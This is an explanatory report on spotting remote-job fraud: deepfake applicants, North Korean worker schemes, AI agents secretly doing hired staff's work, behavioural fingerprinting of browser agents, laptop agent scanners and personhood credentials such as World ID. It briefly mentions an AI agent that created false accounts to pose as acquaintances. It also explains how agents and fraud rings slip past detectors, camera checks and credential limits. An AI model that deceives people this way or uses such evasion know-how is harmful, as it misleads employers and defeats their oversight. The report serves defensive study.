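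His hesitation was reasonable. Blurred backgrounds, beauty filters and cheap webcams can all make a real face look odd, and a mistaken accusation insults an honest applicant. If the company had decided in advance how to follow up on a suspicion, such as with a second call or a meeting, the interviewer wouldn't have to accuse anyone.

Ho and colleagues make a related point about software. Even a perfect detector prevents nothing if its warning comes too late or the person who receives it carries on regardless. They measure the time available as

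margin = time of the decision − time of the intervention

A positive margin means the warning came early enough to act on. An employee who gets a fake video call in which the boss seems to demand a bank transfer may have only minutes to respond. Hiring usually allows more time, because the employer can still back out between the interview and sending out a laptop.

### The Tokyo applicant

In March 2026 an IT company in Tokyo interviewed a man by video for a mid-career job. He said his Japanese was poor because he had grown up in the United States, although his résumé listed Japanese as his native language. He wanted to work entirely from abroad. When the interviewer explained that staff had to come to the office, he excused himself and left after about two minutes, according to Asia Today's *‘Fake Applicants’ with AI-Made Faces… Infiltrating Japanese IT Company Interviews* (2026), which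 relays a report in the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun.

The interviewer became suspicious only after the interview and opened the social media page listed on the résumé. It belonged to Kenbun Yoshii, the chief executive of another Tokyo software company, whose education and career matched the application. Yoshii watched the recording and concluded that someone had used AI to copy his face from public photographs and videos. When he asked about it on X, many people replied that someone with his name had applied to their companies too.

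The newspaper then had three organisations analyse the recording. They judged it anywhere from possibly AI-generated to almost certainly forged. They found an unnatural line between the forehead and hair, eyes that briefly slipped out of alignment, and a mouth that didn't match the voice. The office requirement had already ended the application before anybody recognised the fake.

Ho and colleagues use the case to argue that tests should measure both whether software can classify a video and whether a deception succeeds. They describe the applicant as resisting in-person verification, but that may read too much into his leaving. Attendance was a condition of the job, and nobody had presented it as an identity check. He had also asked to work remotely from abroad, so he might have left for the same reason as an honest engineer in California. His identity is still unknown, and the AI Incident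 Database's *Incident 1421* describes a North Korean connection only as suspected.

Better face-swap software won't defeat a requirement to appear in person. The interviewer could also have opened the social media page before the call, which might have exposed the false identity without an interview.

### One meeting or repeated checks?

Security specialists and recruiters often recommend meeting candidates in person. *Face-to-face interviews urged amid threat of North Korean posers* (Tilo, 2026) reports this advice and describes a large firm that a North Korean remote IT worker infiltrated and blackmailed. The job site Indeed suggests that employers either have candidates meet the team in person or require them to keep their cameras on. The camera requirement is the weaker option because it stops people from hiding behind a blank screen but doesn't rule out a face swap, which also appears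 as a working camera.

A face-to-face meeting rules out false video. The employer can also hold the passport and compare its photograph with the candidate's face. An AI agent working alone can't attend, and a worker who uses a false face on video would have to send someone else. The employer needs to meet only the candidate who is about to get an offer, so it might pay for just one trip per hire.

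However, fraud rings can pay people to attend. *北, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지* (홍, 2026), a Korean account of an NBC News report, describes how North Korean teams hire people from countries such as Iran, Syria and South Africa to take interviews for them. Some of these stand-ins have also met company staff in person. The security firm Flare identified at least 14 Iranians recruited since 2024, at least two of whom got formal offers from US companies. The teams offered some of them $500 a month.

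Employers' precautions probably encouraged the use of stand-ins. Some employers had begun asking candidates to make various movements on camera or to criticise the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, and a hired Iranian can do both. After the stand-in gets the offer, a North Korean takes over the work.

A single meeting can't reveal that switch, but a later check might. If the employer photographs the worker at the meeting, with their agreement, it can compare every later face with a picture it knows shows a real person. Otherwise it may only be comparing one video call with another. According to the New York State Bar Association, Pindrop was in that position when "Ivan X" applied again for the same job eight days later through a different recruiter.

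Repeated checks need a much lower false-rejection rate than a single check. At the Brno rate of 11.1%, about 69% of honest workers would fail at least one of ten weekly checks if the errors were independent. To keep that share to 5% over a year of weekly checks, the system could wrongly reject only about one genuine session in 1,000. A manager who has met the worker can resolve a false alarm in a short conversation, while an automatic lockout could cost the worker a day's pay.

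A manager can also ask about something that only the real colleague should know. Ho and colleagues cite an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive that failed when the recipient of the call asked a question based on shared knowledge. This works better with an employee than with an applicant, who shares almost no history with the employer. It would work poorly against an AI agent that had been doing the job, since the agent could answer from its messages and meeting notes.

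For many remote jobs, the best arrangement is probably one meeting before the employer grants access to anything valuable, then occasional checks against the photograph from that meeting. The meeting would exclude an applicant who is only software, and the later checks would make it harder for a stand-in to disappear after the first day.

### When the face is real

Even a perfect liveness check would show only that a living person was at the camera during the check. A weekly 20-second check covers 1/7,200 of a 40-hour working week. Someone who rents out her identity can take the check herself and let an AI agent do the job for the rest of the week.

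If checks came without warning several times a day, a lender would have to stay near the laptop and would probably want more money, perhaps half the salary, like the "natives" in the Nisos cell. Honest workers would have to put up with the same interruptions.

Someone who lends their identity for a remote job could sit at the laptop all day with the camera on and watch an AI agent write the code. Every camera check would correctly detect a living person with the right face.

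## Can an employer tell from the work itself that an AI agent is doing it?

An employer can often tell that AI software is running on its laptop, but telling whether a person is also doing the job is much harder. Websites can recognise many of today's AI agents by how they type and move the pointer. Employers have a harder problem than websites because many honest employees use AI all day and leave much the same traces as an agent working alone.

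### What an employer can see after hiring

Once someone starts work, an employer can look at their typing and mouse use, their laptop and its connections, their hours, and what they produce. How much the employer can see depends mostly on who owns the computer. A freelance platform, for example, can see a designer log in, send messages and upload a floor plan, but it can't see her draw the plan on her own computer unless she installs its tracking software. An employer that owns the laptop can see far more, which leaves the worker with less privacy.

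| Evidence | Employer, on its own laptop | Website or freelance platform |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, pointing and scrolling | In any program, if it installs software to record them | Only on its own pages |
| Programs and attached devices | Most of them | Little beyond what the browser reports |
| Network connections | Which program connects to which service | The address a visitor connects from and the form of each request |
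| Hours and response times | Logins, messages and meetings | Logins and messages on the site |
| Work produced | Drafts, changes and the final version | Whatever the freelancer uploads |

Most published advice about the laptop comes from the North Korean cases. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists remote-control programs such as AnyDesk and TeamViewer, internet-connected KVM switches, and VPNs, which can hide where a connection comes from. ITPro's *FBI issues guidance for enterprises* adds logins to one account from different countries within a short time, and software for joining more than one call at once. These signs suggest that a worker is somewhere else or has another job, but like the slow keystrokes that Amazon noticed, they don't show who or what is typing.

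The hours a worker keeps are also weak evidence of an AI agent. An agent can answer messages at three in the morning, but so can a parent who is up with a new baby, and an agent's operator can tell it to reply only during office hours.

The finished work may reveal even less. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a study of code changes that programmers generated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and submitted to software projects. The projects eventually accepted 83.8% of them. The programmers presumably chose and checked what they submitted, so the figure doesn't show how an agent would do alone. But it does mean that a manager who regularly receives sound code learns little about who wrote it.

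### How people and agents use a website

A behavioural fingerprint is the pattern of typing, pointing, scrolling and timing that distinguishes a user or program. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested whether such fingerprints separate people from AI agents that operate a web browser. They built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting on a forum. They ran seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, 1,000 times each. They also had 56 students do each task three times on their own computers.

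The website recorded 418 features of each visitor's browser, such as its fonts and screen size, and 50 features of the visitor's behaviour. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into groups, to decide which of the seven agents had produced a session, or whether a human had. They scored it with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of sessions the classifier puts in a group that actually belong there, and *R* is the share of the group's sessions that it finds. A perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.82 with browser data alone and 0.9994 with behaviour alone.

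Pointer movement distinguished agents from people most clearly. A person's pointer moved continuously across the page, while an agent's appeared directly on the button it clicked. Some agents pasted whole answers into a form. Three typed key by key, with average gaps of about 1 to 10 milliseconds, far faster and more regular than human typing. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows keyboard shortcut.

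Wang and colleagues also tested the free bot-blocking tools from Cloudflare, a web security company. The tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, which openly identifies itself to websites. FP-Agent detected all seven, but the researchers had trained it on sessions from the same agents, and Cloudflare's paid services might have done better than its free ones.

An employer could record the same signals on its own web pages, such as an expenses form or a list of software faults. But office work is much more varied than three short tasks, and FP-Agent did worse on tasks it had not been trained on. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser data raised it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. Browser data might add little at a company that issues everyone the same laptop, though,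 since an agent's browser could then look just like a colleague's.

### Human, bot or agent?

Many bot detectors can only classify a session as human or bot. For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues trained four such classifiers on recordings of people and on simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude model operated a Chrome browser. Three of the classifiers classified 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, and the fourth classified none as human.

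The researchers then added "agent" as a third answer and trained new classifiers with examples of agents. These identified every agent session correctly in all 30 test runs. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that two answers cannot represent three kinds of visitor, which is true for a website that wants to treat agents differently from other bots. But the old classifiers had not been trained on agents, and the researchers acknowledge that a two-way detector would catch agents if its training examples labelled them as bots. An employer that only wants to know whether a human is there may not need the third answer.

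The more important finding is that mouse activity revealed the agents. Claude controlled the browser through Playwright, a tool that lets software open pages, click buttons and fill in forms. A physical mouse sends the browser a stream of small movements and wheel turns, which Playwright does not produce. The number of pointer movements per second and the variation in click length were together enough to identify every agent session.

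Choudhary and colleagues had expected the AI's reasoning to show as well. An agent pauses while the model decides what to do, then acts in a quick burst. They designed four measurements to capture this rhythm, but still detected every agent after dropping all four. They also detected the agents that replayed recorded human pointer movements, because the movements still reached the page through Playwright.

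The detector recognises how software controls the browser, which limits what an employer can learn from it. The signal might disappear if a developer connected the same AI model to the computer in a different way, and the researchers expect some such agents to get through. A software tester who runs Playwright scripts as part of her job could set off the detector. A coding agent that never opens a web page would leave no pointer movements to examine.

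The human recordings are also a poor match for office work because they came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. The classifiers still detected every agent after the researchers removed measurements that might only reflect the difference in tasks. But all the agent sessions used the same AI model and automation tool.

### Which agent is it?

A company that allowed one AI agent and forbade another would need to know which one it had found. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sent six agents through seven test pages 30 times each and had 30 people visit the same pages. One page hid a button until the visitor moved the pointer over a panel, and only two of the six agents clicked the button.

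The researchers also collected visits from three web crawlers, programs that follow links and copy pages. They then compared how well different kinds of evidence identified each visitor:

| Evidence | Visitors correctly identified | F1 for people |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour on the page (crawlers left out) | 100% | 1.00 |
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | 0.54 |
| Information sent with each request | 82.0% | 0.95 |
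| How the encrypted connection was set up | 76.7% | 0.97 |

The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked almost identical in their network data, but they could be told apart by their pointer movements and key presses. Timing, measured by the pace of web requests, was the worst evidence for recognising people. How quickly a colleague answers messages is a different measure, but the result is a reason to be careful about judging anyone by pace alone.

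The classifier seems to have recognised people well from network data, but it may partly have learned to recognise the researcher's laptop that the volunteers used. When Kang and colleagues removed features that could identify a particular device or connection, the score for people from connection data fell from 0.97 to 0.84, while the behavioural score stayed at 1.00.

Even that perfect score comes from testing only 30 people, so the test's true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. Suppose a company checked 1,000 remote workers, ten of whom had an agent working in their place. At that rate, the company could catch all ten and still flag 94 honest people, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct. The real rate may be much lower, but a company would need to test far more of its own staff to find out.

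Behavioural fingerprints can also distinguish one person from another. Kang and colleagues cite research on more than 150,000 people, which found that their browsing habits were distinctive and changed only slowly over months. An employer could therefore compare a worker's current behaviour with their past behaviour and notice if someone or something else took over. This wouldn't help if an agent had done the job from the first day, because the employer would be comparing the agent with itself.

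The agents that produced these results mostly made no effort to look human. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) found that defences that work against ordinary agents can fail against agents built to avoid detection.

### AI agents on company laptops

No published study appears to have looked for AI agents doing employees' jobs on real company laptops. Canale and Soulis came closest in November 2026, when they described Agent Detector, a free program that searches Windows laptops for AI agents the company has not approved. They designed it mainly to find agents that well-meaning employees install without asking, rather than agents that people deliberately hide.

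An agent on a laptop typically contacts an AI service and then runs commands. Canale and Soulis point out that ordinary software can do almost exactly the same thing. For any agent, a programmer could write a "behavioural twin", which runs the same commands at the same moments but contacts a service that has nothing to do with AI. If *β* is a program's behaviour and *f* is a detector that looks only at behaviour, then

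*β*(agent) = *β*(twin) implies *f*(agent) = *f*(twin)

The detector must flag both or miss both. To separate them, it has to know which service each program is contacting.

Canale and Soulis tested this on one laptop, running 12 scripts that imitated agents and nine harmless tasks, three of which were twins, five times each. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. Agent Detector, which also checks the service, flagged none of the harmless tasks and found each of the 12 imitation agents in most runs. Some of that success came from the researchers correcting the program after it failed some of the same tests.

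They intend Agent Detector to run once an hour, so it can miss an agent that works in short bursts. In one experiment, scans at random moments caught an agent that connected on and off in 15 out of 40 attempts. If hourly scans did equally well and were independent, the chance of catching such an agent at least once in an eight-hour day would be

1 − (25/40)⁸ ≈ 98%

The program would therefore be very likely to detect an agent that did somebody's whole job, but would usually miss one that spent a minute writing a script. The 98% figure applies only when the program can identify the AI service from a network address reserved for that service. The chance of detection would be much lower for other services.

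Commercial products do something similar. Microsoft announced that its Defender security software can find more than 20 types of AI agent on Windows and Mac computers, and said that most security teams can't see what such agents do. Defender lists each agent with its device and user, according to Microsoft's documentation. But this listing doesn't show that the employee was using the agent. On their test laptop, Canale and Soulis found background services from two AI products that ran even when nobody had opened the products.

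The agent may also run on a different computer. The North Korean workers control employers' laptops from abroad, and an operator could have an agent do the same. A search for AI software on the laptop would then find nothing. The employer's best clue would be the remote connection, which looks the same whether a person or an agent is controlling the laptop.

### When honest workers use AI too

An employer that finds an AI agent on an engineer's laptop has probably found a human engineer who uses AI. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 16% of US employees used AI daily in their work in August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) puts the February figures at 13%, 28% and 50%. Daily use in August was much higher in some of the industries that hire remote workers, at 44%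 in technology and 29% in finance.

These figures make daily AI use a poor sign of an absent worker. Imagine a technology company where an agent has completely replaced 1% of the remote staff, and where 44% of the others use AI every day. Every replaced worker's laptop shows daily AI use. The share of daily users who are absent is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.44) ≈ 2.2%

Finding that a worker uses AI daily has only raised the chance that an AI agent is doing the job from 1% to about 2%, so about 98% of the workers flagged this way are people doing their own jobs.

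Secrecy about using AI isn't much of a clue either. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide in which 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI at work. Some had probably broken a company rule, and others may have worried that a manager would think less of their work.

The problem of behavioural twins is harder to solve here. Suppose two engineers have the same model of laptop and use the same coding agent. One reads every change, rejects some of them and decides what to build next. The other starts the agent in the morning and leaves for her second job. Both laptops could record the same program sending similar requests to the same AI service. Agent Detector could tell agents from their twins by knowing which service was in use, but that doesn't help when both engineers use the same one.

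The two engineers differ in how much of the thinking each of them does. An employer that provides the coding agent could record the instructions people give it and the changes they reject. A long run of accepted changes might mean that nobody is reading them, or just that the agent is good at easy tasks. The instructions could also come from a second AI agent.

Many cases fall between these two engineers, so a company has to decide what it expects a person to do before it can check whether a person is doing it. It might require engineers to review all code before submitting it and to be able to explain how it works. An engineer who lets an agent write everything would meet that standard if she understands and corrects the result, but not if she forwards it unread, even if she spends all day at her desk.

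### Looking for the person instead

A manager can test directly whether a person is doing the work by calling without warning, asking about past decisions or working on a problem together. No one seems to have published measurements of how well these tests expose an AI agent, so the case for them is based mostly on what the person on camera would have to do to pass.

An employer can easily make an unannounced call. Skadden warns that fraudulent North Korean workers tend to be reluctant to join spontaneous video calls. A person who lends her name to an AI agent may be unable to answer because she has another job. But honest workers also miss calls because they are at lunch or collecting a child from school.

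Several unexpected calls are more informative than one. Suppose an honest worker can answer 90% of them and an identity lender only 50%. Over four calls, about 5% of honest workers would miss two or more, compared with 69% of lenders. These percentages of calls answered are invented, and a lender who stays near the laptop would answer many more calls.

Once she answers, the manager can ask about the work. An agent could look up which database the team chose in March, so it would be better to ask why the team rejected the alternative. The manager can then change one of the facts and ask whether the decision would still make sense, so that she has to follow the argument. An agent might still supply good answers, as AI tools already do in interviews, but she would have to read them out quickly enough to sound natural. An honest engineer may have forgotten a decision from six months ago, so a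 bad answer should lead to more questions rather than an accusation.

Pair programming is probably the most demanding test. Two engineers work on the same code together, usually with one typing while they discuss what to do. A colleague can ask the worker to find a fault, propose a repair and explain what it might break. Someone who only appears on camera while an AI does the work would need many of the job's skills to keep up, and people with those skills can usually earn more by taking the job themselves. The worker could still use AI openly during the session, and her colleague would see whether she notices its mistakes.

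An hour of work with a colleague every two weeks would take about 1/80 of a full-time worker's hours, and the same amount of the colleague's. The time needn't be wasted, because the two would be doing real work. But these sessions would not expose a capable engineer who joins every one and leaves the rest of the job to an agent. She would pass any test of whether she is a real person or competent, so an employer that objects would have to rely on its rules about AI and outside jobs.

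Since all these tests can fail, an employer also has reason to limit what any new worker can reach. Security Magazine recommends restricting who can install remote desktop programs and tightly controlling access to sensitive data. These limits reduce the harm an agent can do before anyone notices it, though they don't help detect it. A new engineer might start with access to one project and no customer records, and need a colleague's approval for each change. An agent in that position couldn't hand over passwords it hadn't received, though the limits would also slow an honest engineer down a little.

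## Can a credential prove that someone is a person without saying who?

Cryptographers know how to make a personhood credential, a digital credential that proves its holder is a real and distinct person without revealing who. It would help a job site more than an employer. It could stop one operator from flooding a job site with invented applicants, but an employer needs a new hire's legal name anyway, and the credential does not show who or what does the work afterwards.

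### One each, and untraceable

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes such credentials as a general defence against AI-powered deception online, not as a hiring check. Under the proposal, each issuer should give a person at most one credential, so that nobody can easily collect hundreds. A service should learn only that the holder has a valid credential, and the issuer should not learn where anyone uses it. Even if issuers and services pool their records, they should not be able to connect what one person does at two services.

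The proposal relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography. Every issuer therefore needs evidence from some offline step, though this could be a passport appointment years earlier. The claim that AI can't break the best cryptography is a judgement from 2024, and issuers would have to keep checking it as AI gets better at mathematics.

### From enrolment to expiry

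Suppose a state offers a credential to everyone with a tax number, which is one of the designs Adler and colleagues suggest. A woman proves that a number is hers, and her phone creates two linked keys. The private key stays on the phone. The state adds the public key to a list of valid keys and separately notes that someone has enrolled with her tax number. It can then refuse a second request from her without recording which key is hers. It also has to avoid keeping clues that could link a person to a key, such as the time each key joined the list.

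If she loses her phone, the state can't cancel her key unless it knows which one is hers. She might have a back-up code, or the state might keep an encrypted record linking her to the key, though that would somewhat reduce her privacy. Otherwise she has to wait for the old credential to expire.

When she uses the credential, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a well-known illustration, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. A friend wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is red. He puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or not as he likes, and shows them again. She then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be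 (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

The woman's phone instead proves that it holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the state's list. The service can check the proof but can't tell which key is hers.

Adler and colleagues also want credentials to expire, or holders to prove periodically that they still control them. A thief who steals a credential at a random moment in a 90-day term can use it for 45 days on average. A shorter term would give the thief less time but require honest holders to renew more often.

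### One person, two employers

A service that can't tell holders apart has no way of knowing whether the same person has signed up twice. Designers of digital cash had a similar problem, because they needed to spot a coin that someone had spent twice without tracking who spent it. The solution is for the phone to calculate a separate pseudonym, or nullifier, for each service:

N = H(*s*, *v*)

Here *s* is a secret number on the holder's phone, *v* names the service, and H is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The same *s* and *v* always give the same N, while a different *v* gives a number with no visible connection to the first. The phone also proves that it calculated N correctly, so the holder can't make up a new one.

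Imagine that an engineer applies to the Ohio company, applies there again under another name, and then applies to a bank in Texas. With invented values for N, the employers would see:

| Application | What the phone calculates | What the employer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio company | H(*s*, Ohio company) | 7f3a91 |
| Ohio company, under another name | H(*s*, Ohio company) | 7f3a91 |
| Texas bank | H(*s*, Texas bank) | c20e58 |

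The Ohio company can see that both applications it received came from one credential. If both employers hire her and compare their records, they will find no number in common, so they can't tell from the credential that one person holds both jobs.

Some employers want to know about second jobs. They could agree to use the same *v*, perhaps "US employment", which would give the engineer the same N at each of them. But this would give up the privacy that the credential is meant to protect, because anyone who combined the employers' records could also see where else she had applied, who had turned her down and whether she was trying to leave her current job.

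That privacy would also protect someone who rents out her identity. If she lends her credential for five remote jobs, the employers see five unrelated numbers, so the credential wouldn't help them catch her. They could still do so by comparing the Social Security numbers on their payrolls.

World ID, the largest system of this kind, uses a version of the same formula. *Protocol Internals*, an older World guide for developers, describes combining a secret with a public value that identifies the service and the action. World says services can't link one person's numbers even if they collude. According to its code documentation, each number in the current version works only once, for one action at one service. If the Ohio company treated each vacancy as a separate action, it could detect when one person applied twice for the same vacancy, but not when they applied for two different ones.

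The secret *s* has to be hard to guess. If a system used Social Security numbers as secrets, a computer testing ten million a second could try all one billion nine-digit numbers in 100 seconds and work out whose pseudonym was whose. *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF*, a proposal for building pseudonyms on ordinary online accounts, splits the job of generating them among several servers, because a single server could similarly guess which account each pseudonym came from. According to World's documentation, its current code also uses a group of servers to generate its numbers.

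### Four ways to enrol

The mathematics proves that a key is on the issuer's list, but not that a real person was behind it when the issuer added it. That depends on how people enrol:

| Way to enrol | How someone might cheat | Who misses out | Whom others must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government document | Forged or stolen papers; documents from two countries | People without official papers | The government, and the issuer if it is a separate body |
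| Iris scan | A tampered scanner | People who live far from a scanner or don't want to use one | The scanner's maker and operators |
| Vouching by acquaintances | Accomplices who vouch for invented people; one person known in two circles | Newcomers and people with few contacts | The first members and everyone they admit |
| In-person event | Organisers who hand out extra credentials | People who can't travel at the set time | The organisers |

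Government documents are the easiest place to start because most people have one. British Columbia already issues a similar credential, and government wallets could eventually hold such credentials. But an issuer that accepts photographs of documents faces the same problems with forged and stolen ones that employers do. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document. ESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification*, a United Nations summary of World Bank findings, reports that women, rural people and the less educated are the most likely to lack one.

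With vouching, existing members confirm that they know a newcomer, and software looks for suspicious patterns in who vouches for whom. This can be good evidence that someone exists, but it is weaker evidence that they have enrolled only once. A man could get one credential through his chess club and another through his church. An AI agent might even create false accounts to act as its acquaintances, as the agent in the AISI incident did.

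A vouching network also needs some trusted members to start. Adler and colleagues mention in-person "pseudonym parties" as one way to find them. Everyone attends at the same time, and each person can get only one credential because nobody can be in two places at once. The organisers don't need names or fingerprints, and an AI agent can't attend. But someone who works remotely because she can't easily leave home might not be able to attend.

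### World ID in late 2026

World enrols people with the Orb, a device about the size of a football that photographs their irises. Institute for National Strategic Studies researchers, at the US National Defense University, describe the result as a 12,800-digit iris code. World needs to check that a newcomer's iris does not match anyone already enrolled, and even rare errors add up over so many comparisons. If two different people's irises match with probability *f*, the chance that a newcomer falsely matches at least one of *n* enrolled people is

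1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 17.9 million people enrolled and a false match rate of one in ten million per comparison, the system would wrongly identify about 83% of newcomers as already enrolled. At one in a billion, the figure would be about 1.8%. Both error rates are hypothetical, but they show why a system this large needs a much more precise measurement than an employer comparing one face with one passport.

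*Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Roberts, 2026) reports that World encrypts the identities it scans so that the company can't read them, and keeps no central database of individuals. Some information derived from each iris must still be stored somewhere so that the system can recognise a person who comes back for a second credential. Researchers at the National Defense University warn that the Orb, World's iris scanner, could become a critical vulnerability if a hostile actor controlled it. An iris is also hard to replace if its data leaks. Fortune (2025) reports that regulators have investigated World's developer, Tools for Humanity, in Germany and Argentina, and banned its technology in Spain and Hong Kong.

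People also have to trust the device. Adler and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily confirm that specialised hardware has no back door. World has published the Orb's schematics, which helps, but a published design doesn't prove that a particular Orb follows it.

World's membership figures are easy to confuse because some count everyone with an ID or the app, while others count only verified people. In April 2025 it had about 26.1 million ID holders, but only 12.35 million had verified themselves with an Orb, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*. Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity* reports nearly 40 million app users and over 17 million verified people in January 2026. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gives the company's April 2026 count as 17.9 million, which is probably also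 the number of verified people.

Only about 1.1 million people with a World ID were in North America. Even if they all lived in the United States, that would be roughly one resident in 300. At that rate, perhaps one or two of the roughly 400 applicants to The Markup could have shown one, so an American employer that required a World ID would reject almost everybody.

The business behind World ID has had a mixed year. Tools for Humanity laid off staff in June, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026). In July the World Foundation raised $52.5 million to offer World ID to organisations, consumers and AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026).

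In October World made its ID app available in more than 150 countries, but people can download the app without visiting an Orb. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) lists three proofs that the app can hold. "Proof of Human" requires an Orb and shows that someone is a unique person. "Proof of Presence" needs only a quick check by phone, and "Proof of Attributes" uses government credentials to confirm details such as age or nationality. An employer that accepts a World ID should check which proof it is getting, because a phone check alone would not stop one person from enrolling several times.

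### Badges for people and agents

World announced in October 2026 that Zoom would show a blue badge beside people who had passed World's checks. The investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck are also adopting the technology and will keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees. People prove their identity on a call using their phone's camera and an app that checks them against the encrypted record from the Orb.

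These are checks for colleagues and business contacts, not job applicants. An employer could still use the badge in remote interviews if enough applicants had been to an Orb. It would hinder an unattended agent, because enrolment requires an iris scan. But a masked worker might have a genuine World ID. He could pass the check on his phone while sending Zoom a false face, unless the software also compared the two faces.

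According to Roberts, the badge shows that participants are human and that they are who they claim to be. A personhood credential alone can show only that they are human, because it contains no name. To confirm who they are, someone has to connect the credential to a particular employee. An investment firm may want that connection before it approves a large payment, but the employee is then no longer anonymous to the firm.

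Other products connect AI agents to verified people. In March 2026 World introduced AgentKit, which lets agents act on behalf of verified humans, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*. Axios reports that the software companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools to confirm that a person approved certain actions by an AI system. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World's new products for banks also include checks on AI agents.

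World argues that websites will need such checks because the number of agents can keep growing while the number of people is limited. A shop could then set a limit of two concert tickets per person rather than per agent. World also expects sites to block agents that can't show there is a person behind them, and cites Amazon, which blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse, soon after it launched.

Adler and colleagues predicted that once the agents of trustworthy people carry a proof, agents without one will start to look suspicious. That could help an employer that lets its staff use agents openly. If an agent presented the same N that an engineer had used when she was hired, the employer would know that the agent was using her credential. But a hidden agent doesn't need to present anything, since it can log in with her password and look like her.

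### What would an employer gain?

By the time a US employer pays someone, it has a legal name, a Social Security number and documents for Form I-9. A personhood credential adds little to these. It shows that a real person enrolled with the issuer, but not that the name on the application is theirs or that they live where they claim to. It can also show that the same credential has been used again, though a different person could be using it.

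The credential would be more useful earlier in the hiring process, when an employer has 400 applicants and intends to hire one. With personhood credentials, the employer could check that the applications came from different people and ask only the successful applicant for documents, which would avoid collecting 399 passport scans it didn't need. The privacy gain would be smaller than it sounds, since most résumés already include a name and a list of former employers.

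Limiting each person to one application per vacancy would have done little to stop the North Korean cell that Nisos infiltrated, whose 22 operatives each sent about 7,600 applications in nine months. An operative with a single credential could still apply once to every employer in the country, and the employers could not tell that he had applied elsewhere.

A job site could do better because it handles applications to many different employers. Suppose all of the cell's applications had gone through one site that required a credential and limited each holder to 50 applications a month. Each operative could have sent at most 450 in nine months, and the cell's total would have fallen 94%, from about 167,000 to 9,900. Few honest job-seekers would have reached the limit.

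To get back to its old total, the cell would have needed 371 credentials, 349 more than it had operatives. At $100 each, which is within the range it paid for identity packages and accounts, the extra credentials would have cost $34,900, less than five months' pay for an engineer earning $90,000 a year. A limit like this would seriously hinder a lone operator with one credential, but an organised ring could probably afford to get around it.

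Freelance platforms have the most to gain. Clients often care more about a freelancer's past work than their legal name, and one person can do a lot of damage with many accounts. The North Korean team that GitLab studied had at least 135 invented people. If a platform allowed one account per credential, the team would have needed that many real people to enrol. The platform could also make bans last, because a banned freelancer trying to open a new account would produce the same N. If it accepted credentials from three issuers, a freelancer could have up to three accounts, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, but that is still far fewer than 135.

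### Lending and selling credentials

A real person can pass the check and then hand the account to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if people can secretly lend their credentials without limit. Similarly, bots already send CAPTCHAs to people who solve them for a fraction of a cent each. Adler and colleagues argue only that limits would keep the abuse of credentials small, because someone who gives an agent their only verified account on a dating site can run one false profile instead of hundreds.

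Limiting people to one credential per issuer should also raise the price of a credential, because fewer are available to buy and a person who sells theirs loses access to the services that require it. This reasoning is weaker for loans, because a person who lends their credential for an employer's check can still use it afterward.

The limits also work best within a single service, while a remote-job fraud usually needs only one worker at each employer. Someone who lends her credential to agents at five companies stays within a limit of one per company. If one company finds out and bans her, the other four won't recognise her from the credential. N = H(*s*, *v*) protects honest workers from being tracked, but it also makes it harder for employers to warn one another.

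Expiry helps more against bought or stolen credentials than against lent ones. A buyer has to return to the seller for each renewal and a thief can't renew at all, but a willing lender can renew whenever the issuer asks. Adler and colleagues suggest that issuers could also check periodically that a credential is still with its original holder, but warn that this is hard to do without weakening privacy. Some issuers may therefore find short expiry dates easier.

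If a credential required repeated face checks, like the one World's app makes with the phone's camera, someone who lent hers out would have to stay available and would probably charge more. Unannounced camera checks at work would have the same effect.

Changes that help honest users may also help people who lend out their credentials. In April 2026 World replaced credentials tied to one device with accounts that work on several, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. This is convenient for people who buy a new phone, but without a face check, a lender might be able to add the operator's phone to her account and keep using her own.

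### Who decides who counts as a person?

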